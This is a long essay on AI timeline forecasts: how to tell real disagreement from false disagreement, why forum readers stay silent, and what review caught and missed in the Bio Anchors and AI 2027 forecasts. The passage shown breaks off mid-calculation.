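# Getting real disagreement on AI timeline forecasts within like-minded communities

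## What an AI timeline forecast says and what counts as disagreeing with it

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated milestone. The milestone may be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or something narrower, such as the automation of programming at an AI company. Academics, AI companies, forecasting platforms and small research groups publish these forecasts, and governments, funders and people choosing careers plan around them. Much of the most detailed work appears on two web forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where most readers already take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously. A forecast can receive a lot of praise there without anyone having tried to refute it. To tell whether anyone has tried, readers need to know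 what counts as disagreement. Comparing the years two people name isn't enough, because they may have different milestones in mind or spread their probability differently across dates.

### Mode, median and tail

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, works at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and publishes full distributions instead of single dates. In early 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord worked through one of them in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The milestone was an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the AI Futures Project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. Ord sorted Kokotajlo's probabilities by US presidential term:

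| When TED-AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| By January 2029 | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

In Kokotajlo's forecast, the mode, or single most likely year, was 2028, and the median, the date with half the probability before it, was 2030. Kokotajlo also put 10% on dates after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates. Most timeline forecasts are similarly lopsided, with a long tail of late dates, because AI cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed for decades.

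Because of this shape, Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by the end of the year he considered most likely for its arrival. The most likely period also depends on the length of the periods being compared. The most likely year fell in the current presidential term, but the most likely term was the next one.

Cutting the distribution at a date turns it into a probability for a yes-or-no question, such as "TED-AI by the end of 2028?", and an outcome can then score it. The usual measure is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster says 80% and another says 30%:

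- If the event happens, they score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.
- If it does not, they score (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

### Different years, same opinion

The most common false disagreement arises when people forecast different milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, separates three events: a capability first exists, companies deploy it widely, and its effects on society become measurable. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major impact on labour until 2045 can both be right.

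The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. The 2,778 AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the same survey produced a median of 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may reflect a considered view that adoption will be slow, but some is probably a reaction to the phrasing, and the paper lists the gap among the survey's framing effects.

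Confusing a mode with a median causes a subtler misunderstanding. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of runaway AI progress. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander had a later median and suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

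Several newspapers then reported in early 2026 that the group had pushed back its prediction. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared the old mode with a new figure of a different kind. Some used the date the group's new model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of the model's simulated runs. Others attributed to Kokotajlo a date on the project's website that was based on the inputs of his colleague Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller change than readers of the headlines would have thought.

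Whether the mode was a fair choice is a separate argument. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Broad Timelines*, one reader called it "a bit disingenuous" to build a public scenario around a year by which its authors thought the event would probably not have happened. A co-author replied that using the mode seemed fine if it lay between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. The two could hold identical distributions, since they were disagreeing about how to communicate a forecast.

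Unstated conditions can also make people who agree appear to disagree. The November 2026 forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" of AI development. Suppose Ann gives a milestone a 60% chance by some date on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent the milestone by then. Her unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If Bob says 42% with no conditions, he and Ann agree, though their published numbers are 18 percentage points apart.

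Forecasts also differ in how much they take other people's opinions into account. Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, but noted that this was mostly a personal view, with little deference to others. Accounting for other experts' opinions made the commenter's distribution a bit wider and its median later. The commenter published the personal forecast to avoid "deference cascades", in which everyone copies everyone else.

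### The same year for incompatible reasons

Ann might expect AI to take over programming in 2028 and then need five more years to match experts at everything else. Bob might expect AI to take over programming only in 2032 but match experts at everything else within a year. Both forecast expert-level AI in 2033, but by 2030 one of them will look badly wrong about programming, and they would give a government quite different advice about how much warning to expect.

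A milder version appeared in the LessWrong comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A commenter first said their forecast fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking the numbers, they corrected this, saying they were close to Lifland on both of the project's main milestones, but earlier on the automation of coding and later on TED-AI. They added that these views were not very stable on reflection, so a gap of a year or so between two similar forecasts may not mean much.

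### Four things to disagree about

Two people answering the same question can still disagree about the data, the structure of the model, the values of its parameters, or how much weight to give a model relative to judgement. They could disagree in all of these ways about a calculation in the AI Futures Project's August update.

The calculation concerns "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programming work. It estimates when uplift will reach the level that corresponds to the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines that milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate, the waiting time is

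doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)].

Readers can dispute the data behind a forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) draws on surveys in which staff at the AI company Anthropic put their uplift at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times. Employees of an AI company probably overrate its products, as the update acknowledges. It argues that a constant bias would barely change the growth rate, so the objection matters only if the bias has been growing. Better measurement could settle this dispute about evidence.

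People who disagree about a forecast's parameter values still accept the same picture of how AI progress works. The survey figures imply a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five. Starting from an uplift of 4 and a target of 20, a doubling time of five months gives a wait of about 13 months, and three and a half gives about nine. The project's full model puts the target nearer 32 in its median case, which lengthens the 13-month wait to 17 months.

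People can disagree about a forecast's structure, such as whether automation follows smoothly from uplift at all. Structural choices can affect a forecast much more than parameter values do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that when the group rebuilt its model, the forecast date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. Much of the shift came from expecting AI research to accelerate less before that point.

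Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, are the clearest example of two people disagreeing. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, while Lifland's for AGI was around 2031 when *AI 2027* came out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, thinks they disagree about what follows from better benchmark scores. Its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that they don't expect different scores from the next models. In its survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. If Epoch AI is right, another year of benchmark results will do little to bring Lifland and Erdil closer to agreement.

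The weight a forecaster gives the model is the easiest of the four to miss because it doesn't appear in the model, so a critic who attacks only the equations won't address it. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's personal median for the Automated Coder in January 2026 was about a year and a half later than the model's output. For TED-AI, it was a year and a half earlier than the model's output, because Lifland thought the model left out things that would speed up the last stretch, such as the automation of hardware research. Similarly, Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is longer than the surveys imply, partly because Kokotajlo deferred to two colleagues who felt that growth was slower.

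### A test for real disagreement

Two people really disagree about a forecast when they understand the question the same way, still differ in their probabilities or reasoning, and will state and defend their views. The practical test is whether each can state the other's view in terms the other accepts, and whether they would give different numbers on the same well-defined question.

To run it, the two people first write out the question, including the milestone, the date, the judge and any conditions. Each writes a probability before seeing the other's. They then take turns explaining why the other person gave their probability, and that person corrects the explanation until it is right. If their probabilities match but their explanations conflict, as with Ann and Bob and their shared 2033, they should move to an earlier event for which their explanations imply different probabilities, such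 as the automation of coding by 2030. If they can't find any question on which their probabilities differ, they probably differ only in emphasis. Ord suspects that much of the timelines debate is like this, with one camp stressing that AI could transform the world within a few years and the other that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both statements are true under Ord's own probability distribution.

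Some differences pass at least the numerical half of the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among forecasters who specialise in AI and 8% among superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. This must be the superforecasters' figure, since the specialists started at 20%. Whether AI can outperform researchers on such projects therefore looks like a crux for superforecasters, meaning a question whose answer would substantially change their forecasts.

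Defining a forecast's milestone precisely can make the forecast less useful for planning. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* complained that people would argue for years over whether Ord's milestone, AI powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned, had arrived. Ord replied that a more precise milestone, such as AI able to do 99% of today's remote jobs, would force the forecaster to estimate how hard the last 1% of jobs are, which hardly matters for planning. Ord has a point, but a vague milestone protects a forecast from every critic, friendly or hostile. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes this complaint about the *State of AI Report*, an annual industry review whose October 2026 edition predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. It seems better to keep the vague milestone for planning and argue over several precise ones near it.

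### How the two forums work

LessWrong began in 2009 as a site about reasoning well and has become a main venue for discussing AI risk. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The two sites share many readers and much of their design.

Readers on both forums can vote on a comment in two ways. They use karma votes to show whether they value the comment, which raises or lowers the author's karma, and agreement votes to show whether they think it is right, which doesn't affect karma. A reader can therefore reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. Members with more karma cast stronger votes. Defenders of that rule say these members tend to have better judgement and are less likely to be fake accounts, but users of the Effective Altruism Forum have debated whether the rule does more harm than good.

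The second vote, on agreement, improves on a single score but carries little information about a forecast. A reader who clicks "agree" under a comment defending a 2030 median has not given a probability or indicated whether they found the data, the model or the conclusion convincing.

Much criticism also happens before publication, when authors circulate drafts privately in shared documents and revise them in response. Comments under a long critique of the *AI 2027* model by the pseudonymous writer titotal show that both sides do this. One commenter said they had read a draft of the critique and sent feedback. Another pointed out that the *AI 2027* team had sent its full draft, including background research, to Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI methods. Outsiders see only the finished text, so they can't tell which objections the author addressed and which the author dismissed.

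### Published forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts disagree widely, but most of the disagreement is between groups. The forecasts below use different milestones, so they disagree less than their dates suggest, and some of the later dates come from forecasts that are already months old. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less.

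- All the authors of the AI Futures Project's November update think that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows things down.
- Experts in a November news report by Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, say that superintelligent AI may come as soon as next year.
- The forecasting platform Metaculus had a community median of about 2033 for AGI in early 2026, on criteria that Sarma and colleagues consider easier to meet than many definitions.
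- Ord, in a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), kept to a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred.
- The experts on LEAP, a standing forecasting panel, gave a median of 2050 for AGI and its superforecasters 2047, both on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

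## Telling silence from agreement

A forecast on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum may get a few hundred votes and a few dozen comments, while most of its readers say nothing. Its author can't safely count these silent readers as agreeing, because people who doubt a forecast often have good reasons for not saying so, and most of those reasons have little to do with the forecast's quality.

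### Why doubters say nothing

Some people who disagree stay silent because they expect that speaking up will change nothing. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) asked readers to correct its account of how Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had treated AI timelines. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong, mentioned having disliked the title *AI 2027*, which seemed likely to damage its authors' credibility once 2027 came. Yudkowsky "didn't bother pushing back" because an objection seemed unlikely to have any effect.

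This surprised one of the scenario's co-authors. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice before choosing a title, was not strongly attached to its choice, and would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch. Yudkowsky then acknowledged that staying silent may have been an error. The co-author was guessing about what the team would have done, and had a reason to appear open to criticism. But the co-author had argued for a different title, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, and an objection from Yudkowsky could have helped.

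Yudkowsky was pessimistic partly because he believed that his long critique of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, which had a median of 2050 for transformative AI, had roughly no effect on the funder. Other commenters on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* disputed his picture of the funder, and one said that many of its staff had expected transformative AI sooner than the official numbers suggested. Critics can therefore misjudge how much influence they have. Authors can test whether critics are staying silent out of resignation by announcing which parts of a draft they can still change and until when, and by listing what earlier comments changed. If objections then arrive, resignation explains some of the earlier silence.

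Other doubters stay quiet because working out and writing up an objection takes effort. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger recounts running the *AI 2027* code and distrusting its assumption that growth might be "superexponential", meaning that each doubling of AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human) takes less time than the one before. The blogger set the probability of such growth to about zero, without working out or writing up how oddly the assumption behaved.

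In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) admits to being happy at first to dismiss the forecast and wait for it to fail. titotal read the code only after the scenario kept spreading, helped by a video with millions of views, and published the critique in June 2025, over two months after *AI 2027* appeared. Anyone judging the forecast in May would not have found this critique, although titotal already thought little of the work. To find such doubters, an author can offer a one-minute form asking which input they would change, and to what. If fifty people answer after only two had commented, the effort of commenting explains much of the earlier silence.

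Some readers hold back because they like what a forecast achieves. In the discussion of the *AI 2027* title, one commenter thought AI would probably arrive later than in the scenario but approved of the title because it drew attention. People also hide short timelines for strategic reasons. Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 whose hosts, advisers close to Open Philanthropy, took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of a confidential event, so outsiders can't check it. An author can at least ask readers separately whether the forecast is right and whether it was good to publish it.

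Finally, the exact date may not matter to a reader. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think most timeline updates shouldn't change anyone's plans. titotal similarly ended the critique by recommending plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. Lifland basically agreed about timelines, but replied that such advice is hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely the possibilities are. Lifland also pointed out that titotal hadn't given a probability for AGI by, say, 2030. So even after a very long critique that showed where their reasoning differed, readers didn't know how far apart their probabilities were.

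A forecaster can ask readers what they would do differently if the median forecast moved by ten years. Someone who answers "nothing" has little reason to look for mistakes in the forecast, so their silence is weak evidence that they agree.

### The argument over the word "bad"

Fear of seeming hostile is harder to document, because people who stay quiet for that reason seldom say so. The reception of titotal's critique shows what they might be afraid of. Lifland and Kokotajlo, whose forecast it criticized, took it well. Lifland thanked titotal for both of them on the day it appeared and conceded several mistakes, but someone else complained about the tone.

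In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) called the substance of titotal's critique excellent but objected to the word "bad" in its title, arguing that readers would have understood without it that titotal strongly disagreed. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the word. He argued that titotal had already engaged with the *AI 2027* team at length in private and was now telling the wider community that a prestigious model did not deserve its prestige. Many people read only the title, he said, so the title had to state that message. Mowshowitz granted that the title suited that purpose but hoped that a critic would have a better purpose.

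One LessWrong user thought it unfair to hold titotal to this standard, since *AI 2027* had used storytelling and a publicity campaign to raise its own standing. Another replied that a title should make a specific claim, such as that the graphs are unjustified, rather than just call the work bad. A third reluctantly came to accept that norm but noted that it discourages criticism from outsiders.

Mowshowitz also listed the headlines of titotal's other posts, many of them sceptical about AI, and stopped just short of saying that titotal had an axe to grind. Critics deciding whether to post will notice that readers may go through their old work this way. Authors who want criticism should probably put up with rude titles, since these are only a small embarrassment and authors never hear from critics who decide not to post. Authors can also invite anonymous comments alongside signed ones. If the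 anonymous comments on the same draft are much harsher, people signing their names have been holding back disagreement out of politeness.

### Deference and information cascades

Readers may also stay quiet because they trust other people's judgement more than their own. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can mislead a whole group. In its model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has private evidence, which may be misleading, and can see what earlier people chose but not why.

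Suppose readers are choosing in turn whether to endorse a forecast that is as likely to be sound as unsound. Each reader's private impression is right 70% of the time. The first reader follows their impression. If the second reader's impression matches the first reader's choice, they make the same choice. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second reader tosses a coin.

If the first two readers have both endorsed the forecast, the third should endorse it too, even with an unfavourable impression. The first endorsement certainly reflected a favourable impression and the second probably did, and together they outweigh the third reader's own. The fourth reader knows this, so they learn nothing new from the third endorsement and face the same decision. The result is an information cascade, in which everyone from then on endorses the forecast and nobody's private doubts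 become public. Two initial rejections start a cascade of rejections in the same way. If the first two readers split, the third is in the same position as the first.

When the forecast is in fact sound, the first two readers

- both endorse it with probability 0.7² + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 59.5%;
- both reject it with probability 0.3² + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%;
- split with probability 21%, after which the process begins again.

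The chance of ending in the wrong cascade is therefore 19.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5), or about 25%. An unsound forecast has the same chance of being wrongly endorsed. The hundredth reader, following a seemingly unanimous crowd, is right about 75% of the time, barely better than the 70% they would get alone. If 21 readers had each published their own impression, the majority would have been right about 97% of the time.

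A respected first reader can make things worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of this research, describes a case where the first mover's evidence is very slightly better than everyone else's. The second person then always copies the first, as does everyone after them, so the group's choices reflect only the first person's evidence. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior, which reduces this problem. An author can do the same by asking the least prominent readers for their views first.

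According to the review, cascades arise when people choose from a few options, because a small difference in private evidence then often doesn't change their choice. If people can choose anything on a continuous scale, their choices usually reveal their evidence, and later readers can learn from it. A probability is close to continuous, unlike an agreement vote. Authors who want to know whether readers are deferring should therefore collect probabilities and reasons before sharing their own forecast, and then see how much the answers bunch together afterwards.

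The 25% figure is an illustration, not an error rate for LessWrong, where people can explain themselves in comments. Real people also follow their own evidence more than the model assumes. In laboratory tests with 40 people deciding in turn, a cascade formed and lasted in only 8 of 116 sequences. Even in the model, cascades rest on so little evidence that one public signal no better than a single person's can break them. Seemingly settled opinion about a forecast might therefore change quickly after one good critique.

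### Doubts that never reach the discussion

Discussion may fail to bring out what people know even when nobody is deferring. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), students in groups of four chose between three candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points against four for each rival. In some groups, every member read everything about the candidates. In others, each member read only two of A's good points, with no overlap, so the group together still had all eight.

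Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Only about 18% of the other groups did, although their members could have pooled all the facts by talking. Stasser and Titus's explanation is that people tend to bring up facts that favour what they already prefer, and that a fact everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each of four members has a one-in-three chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 80% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 33% of the time.

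Later experiments suggest when this is likely to happen. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants to choose well, but most groups still chose the inferior option. Believing that the question has a findable answer helps more. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) had students discuss a murder mystery. Groups who thought they had enough evidence to solve it did better than groups who thought they could only make a judgement. The date of AGI looks like a matter of judgement, so people discussing it may look less hard for the decisive fact. But they can find out whether a forecast's code does what its author describes.

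Disagreement at the start helps too. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision of this kind. Groups hardly ever found the best candidate when all their members began with the same wrong preference, but they did better when members began with different preferences, even when none had started with the right one.

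On a timelines forum, everyone knows the headline benchmark trends. One reader might also know how graders scored a particular benchmark, and another how long a hospital takes to approve new software. A forum thread stays open for months, so readers have more time to mention such facts than they would in a short meeting. An author can draw them out sooner by asking each reader for one relevant fact that the others probably don't know.

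When like-minded people do pool what they know, they may all move further in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists call this group polarization. Stasser and Titus use an example to show how it can happen without social pressure. There are seven arguments for a view and four against, all equally strong. Each of three people knows all four arguments against the view and five of those for it. Four of those five are known to everyone, and the fifth is different for each person. Before talking, each person knows five arguments for the view and four against. Afterwards, each knows seven for and four against, and all three are more confident.

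In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested this with about 60 Coloradans in ten groups, some from liberal Boulder and some from conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberal groups generally became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, even in their anonymous answers, and opinions within the groups became more alike. A forum whose readers mostly expect AGI soon might drift towards earlier dates in the same way. Those dates could still be right, since the three people in the example with seven arguments end up better informed, and recent AI progress has been faster than most outsiders expected. But growing confidence on a forum is weak evidence that anyone has looked for the opposing arguments.

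Experiments on numerical estimates are closer to forecasting, and their results conflict. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let them revise each answer over five rounds (*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, 2011). Some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw every answer, and a control group saw none. Seeing other people's answers made the estimates more alike and the students more confident, but did not make the group as a whole more accurate. Simon Farrell replied the same year that individual students' estimates had improved.

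Becker, Brackbill and Centola, in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people. When everyone exchanged answers with the same number of others, the group's average became more accurate as people revised. People whose first answers were accurate tended to revise less, which pulled the others towards them. When one central person influenced everyone, the average moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate. Discussion of AI timelines is probably closer to the second arrangement, since a handful of forecasters get most of the attention. However, the experimental questions all had known answers, and nobody can yet say which AGI forecasters started closest to the truth.

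### How much silence is worth

Silence is still some evidence, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a forecast has a serious flaw with probability 50%. Each person who checks it has a 1.5% chance of finding the flaw and reporting it, independently of the others, and nobody reports a flaw that isn't there. If n people check and none reports anything, the probability of a flaw falls to

0.985ⁿ ÷ (0.985ⁿ + 1).

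| People who checked and reported nothing | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 42.5% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 200 | 5% |

Silence from 20 checkers should hardly change anyone's mind, but silence from 200 is quite reassuring. The 1.5% chance that a checker finds and reports a flaw is invented, but it isn't absurdly low. It could combine a 10% chance of looking at the right part of the forecast, a 50% chance of then noticing the flaw, and a 30% chance of telling anyone. The reasons for silence above mostly lower the chance of telling anyone, which an author can easily raise. If it rises from 30% to 90%, silence from the same 20 people lowers the probability of a flaw to 28%. Getting people to look in the right place matters even more. If five people each have a 30% chance of finding and reporting the flaw, their silence lowers the probability to 14%, which is lower than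 it would be after silence from 100 casual checkers.

The calculation overstates how much silence tells us, because it treats the checkers as independent. Readers of the same forum have read the same posts and may share blind spots. Suppose that half of all serious flaws are ones nobody on the forum would notice. Silence from 200 checkers then lowers the probability of a flaw only to 34%, and adding more checkers from the same forum cannot bring it below a third. Adding ten outsiders might therefore help more than adding another thousand regulars.

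It is also easy to overestimate n. Someone can read and enjoy a scenario without checking the model behind it. According to the *AI 2027* team, almost none of the people who received later drafts of the scenario looked at the timelines write-up that came with them.

### Where critics do speak up

Both forums can be receptive to criticism. By the time Mowshowitz wrote about titotal's critique, it had 273 karma on LessWrong and 213 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Mowshowitz, who posts prolifically, had never received as much for a single post on either site. People with inside knowledge, including an engineer who knew when one of Open Philanthropy's models had taken shape, also answered Yudkowsky's request for contradiction by disputing particular claims.

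Forum readers reward a long, technical critique of a famous forecast, and they will correct a specific claim when the author asks them to. Doubters who stay silent because they expect hostility are probably too pessimistic, at least if they are willing to write that kind of critique. But karma measures only how readers respond to critiques that someone has written. The blogger who privately set a parameter to zero received no votes for it, so an author looking at the scores would not have known that this doubt existed.

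Silence remains weak evidence about a forecast that is new or little known. Mowshowitz concluded from titotal's delay that authors who want peer review must earn it by attracting views. Most timeline forecasts never get a video with millions of views, and a critic with a free weekend will sensibly spend it on one that did. Silence is no evidence at all about changes that readers don't know about. In 2025 Lifland put a revised timelines model on the *AI 2027* website without announcing it, and later apologised for this. titotal happened to notice, but nobody could infer anything from other readers' silence.

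Once a well-known forecast and its code have been public for months, someone who finds a serious flaw will probably report it, because the forums reward them for doing so. The main uncertainty is whether anyone has looked at the relevant part. An author can find out by asking readers which pages they read closely, which calculations they repeated and which parameters they changed, and counting only those who did any of this as checkers.

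## Getting the model checked: what review caught and missed in two published forecasts

Hundreds of people commented on *AI 2027* before it came out, but hardly any of them looked at the model behind its dates. Critics argued for years about the premises of an earlier forecast, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, but its date was probably wrong because of one of its inputs.

### Biological anchors, 2020

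Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and wanted to date transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report used the human brain as a guide to how much computing power such an AI would need. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by Scott Alexander, goes through the method. In outline:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
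2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with today's methods, to train a neural network that does as much. The answer is enormous.
3. Reduce that figure over time as algorithms improve.
4. Find the year when cheaper chips and bigger budgets make the training affordable.

Nobody knows how much training a brain-sized network needs, so Cotra spread probability over several estimates, or anchors. A low one was the computation a single brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation nervous systems have done during evolution. The weighted anchors gave the median of 2050.

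Cotra wrote the report with help from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and posted a draft on LessWrong in September 2020, asking for comments. Criticism continued for years. One winning entry in a 2022 criticism contest run by effective altruists questioned whether the AI designs of the time could scale up to AGI at all. It also disputed that evolution's computation sets the latest possible date. Repeating evolution's search only works if the designs being searched include one that could become AGI, and nobody knows how to specify such a set. If these objections were right, the forecast was too early.

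Yudkowsky criticized the forecast from the other side in a long essay of December 2021, arguing that forecasters had tried biology-inspired timelines before and that the method never worked. He later summarized the essay in three points: nobody knew the date, Cotra's premises were clearly false, and if he had to say which way her forecast was wrong, its date was too late.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied three weeks later. He valued the report mainly as a way to put rough bounds on the date, and thought most of Yudkowsky's objections didn't affect that use.

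In early 2026 Alexander returned to the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that much of it had held up. The report correctly predicted the AI boom and the importance of scale, and the assumptions its contemporaries challenged have mostly proved sound. But its headline date no longer looks plausible. Most forecasts Alexander takes seriously now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error.

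One explanation is that Cotra got only one input badly wrong, the speed at which algorithms improve. A later model by Tom Davidson gives this some support. It used the same brain-based estimate of the computing power AGI needs and gave a date of 2040, but computing power and algorithms then both improved faster than Davidson had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with the newer figures gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The group thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record overall, nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's verdict. It cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who since 2001 has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. It also judges the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected human-level AI by 2010, more generously than Yudkowsky does.

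A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a less comfortable explanation, that social pressure may have more or less settled the answer in advance. In that case, if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, some other parameter would have shifted until the date sounded reasonable. The reader didn't suspect deliberate deception and didn't know which explanation was closer to the truth.

Yudkowsky is harsher in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, where he argues that bad timelines, reached by invalid reasoning, controlled where Open Philanthropy's money went. Some commenters thought his forecast and Cotra's were closer in accuracy than he suggested. One worked out that if AGI arrives by 2036, Yudkowsky's implied forecast will have given that outcome roughly four times the probability that Open Philanthropy's did, an advantage of only "a couple bits". Another thought that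 if AI able to destroy humanity arrives after 2037, Cotra's explicit forecast will look better than Yudkowsky's implicit one.

They also argued about whether a critic should have to say which way a forecast errs. One commenter thought Yudkowsky should have said only that if AGI comes late, it won't be for the report's reasons. Yudkowsky thought it fair for someone who has offered a best estimate to ask which way it errs. He seems right, because a forecaster who hears only that the premises are false doesn't know how to adjust the estimate. The most useful part of the essay was its claim that the report's estimate was too late.

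### Who read what before *AI 2027* came out

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, described the review of *AI 2027* as the most intense he had seen for any big writing project. Dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, commented on dozens of drafts, and the reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

Most of these comments concerned the story. Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and others argued for its dates in a separate supplement, where they forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI company's coding work 30 times as fast as its engineers and at one-thirtieth of the cost.

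The team did ask a few people to review the supplement itself, mostly forecasters from the company FutureSearch, which it then added as an author. By Lifland's account, the team mainly wanted their estimates of the parameters and didn't specifically ask what they thought of the model's structure. They formed some opinions about the structure anyway, and much preferred one of the model's two versions. But no reviewer raised the problems that critics found later.

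This isn't very surprising, since someone who has to supply a doubling time will think about that number and take for granted the curve it goes into. The reviewers also became co-authors, which made them less independent.

Lifland estimated that the timelines model got about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and was surprised that so much of the best criticism was about the model. A LessWrong commenter gave two reasons: a model built with so little effort will have more obvious mistakes, and the scenario was newsworthy because of its early date.

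### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

The simpler version of the model extends METR's trend in time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled human. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put the required horizon at 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland put it at ten years.

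In about 45% of the simulated runs, the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, every 4.5 months in the central case. In another 45%, growth is superexponential: the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. So n doublings take

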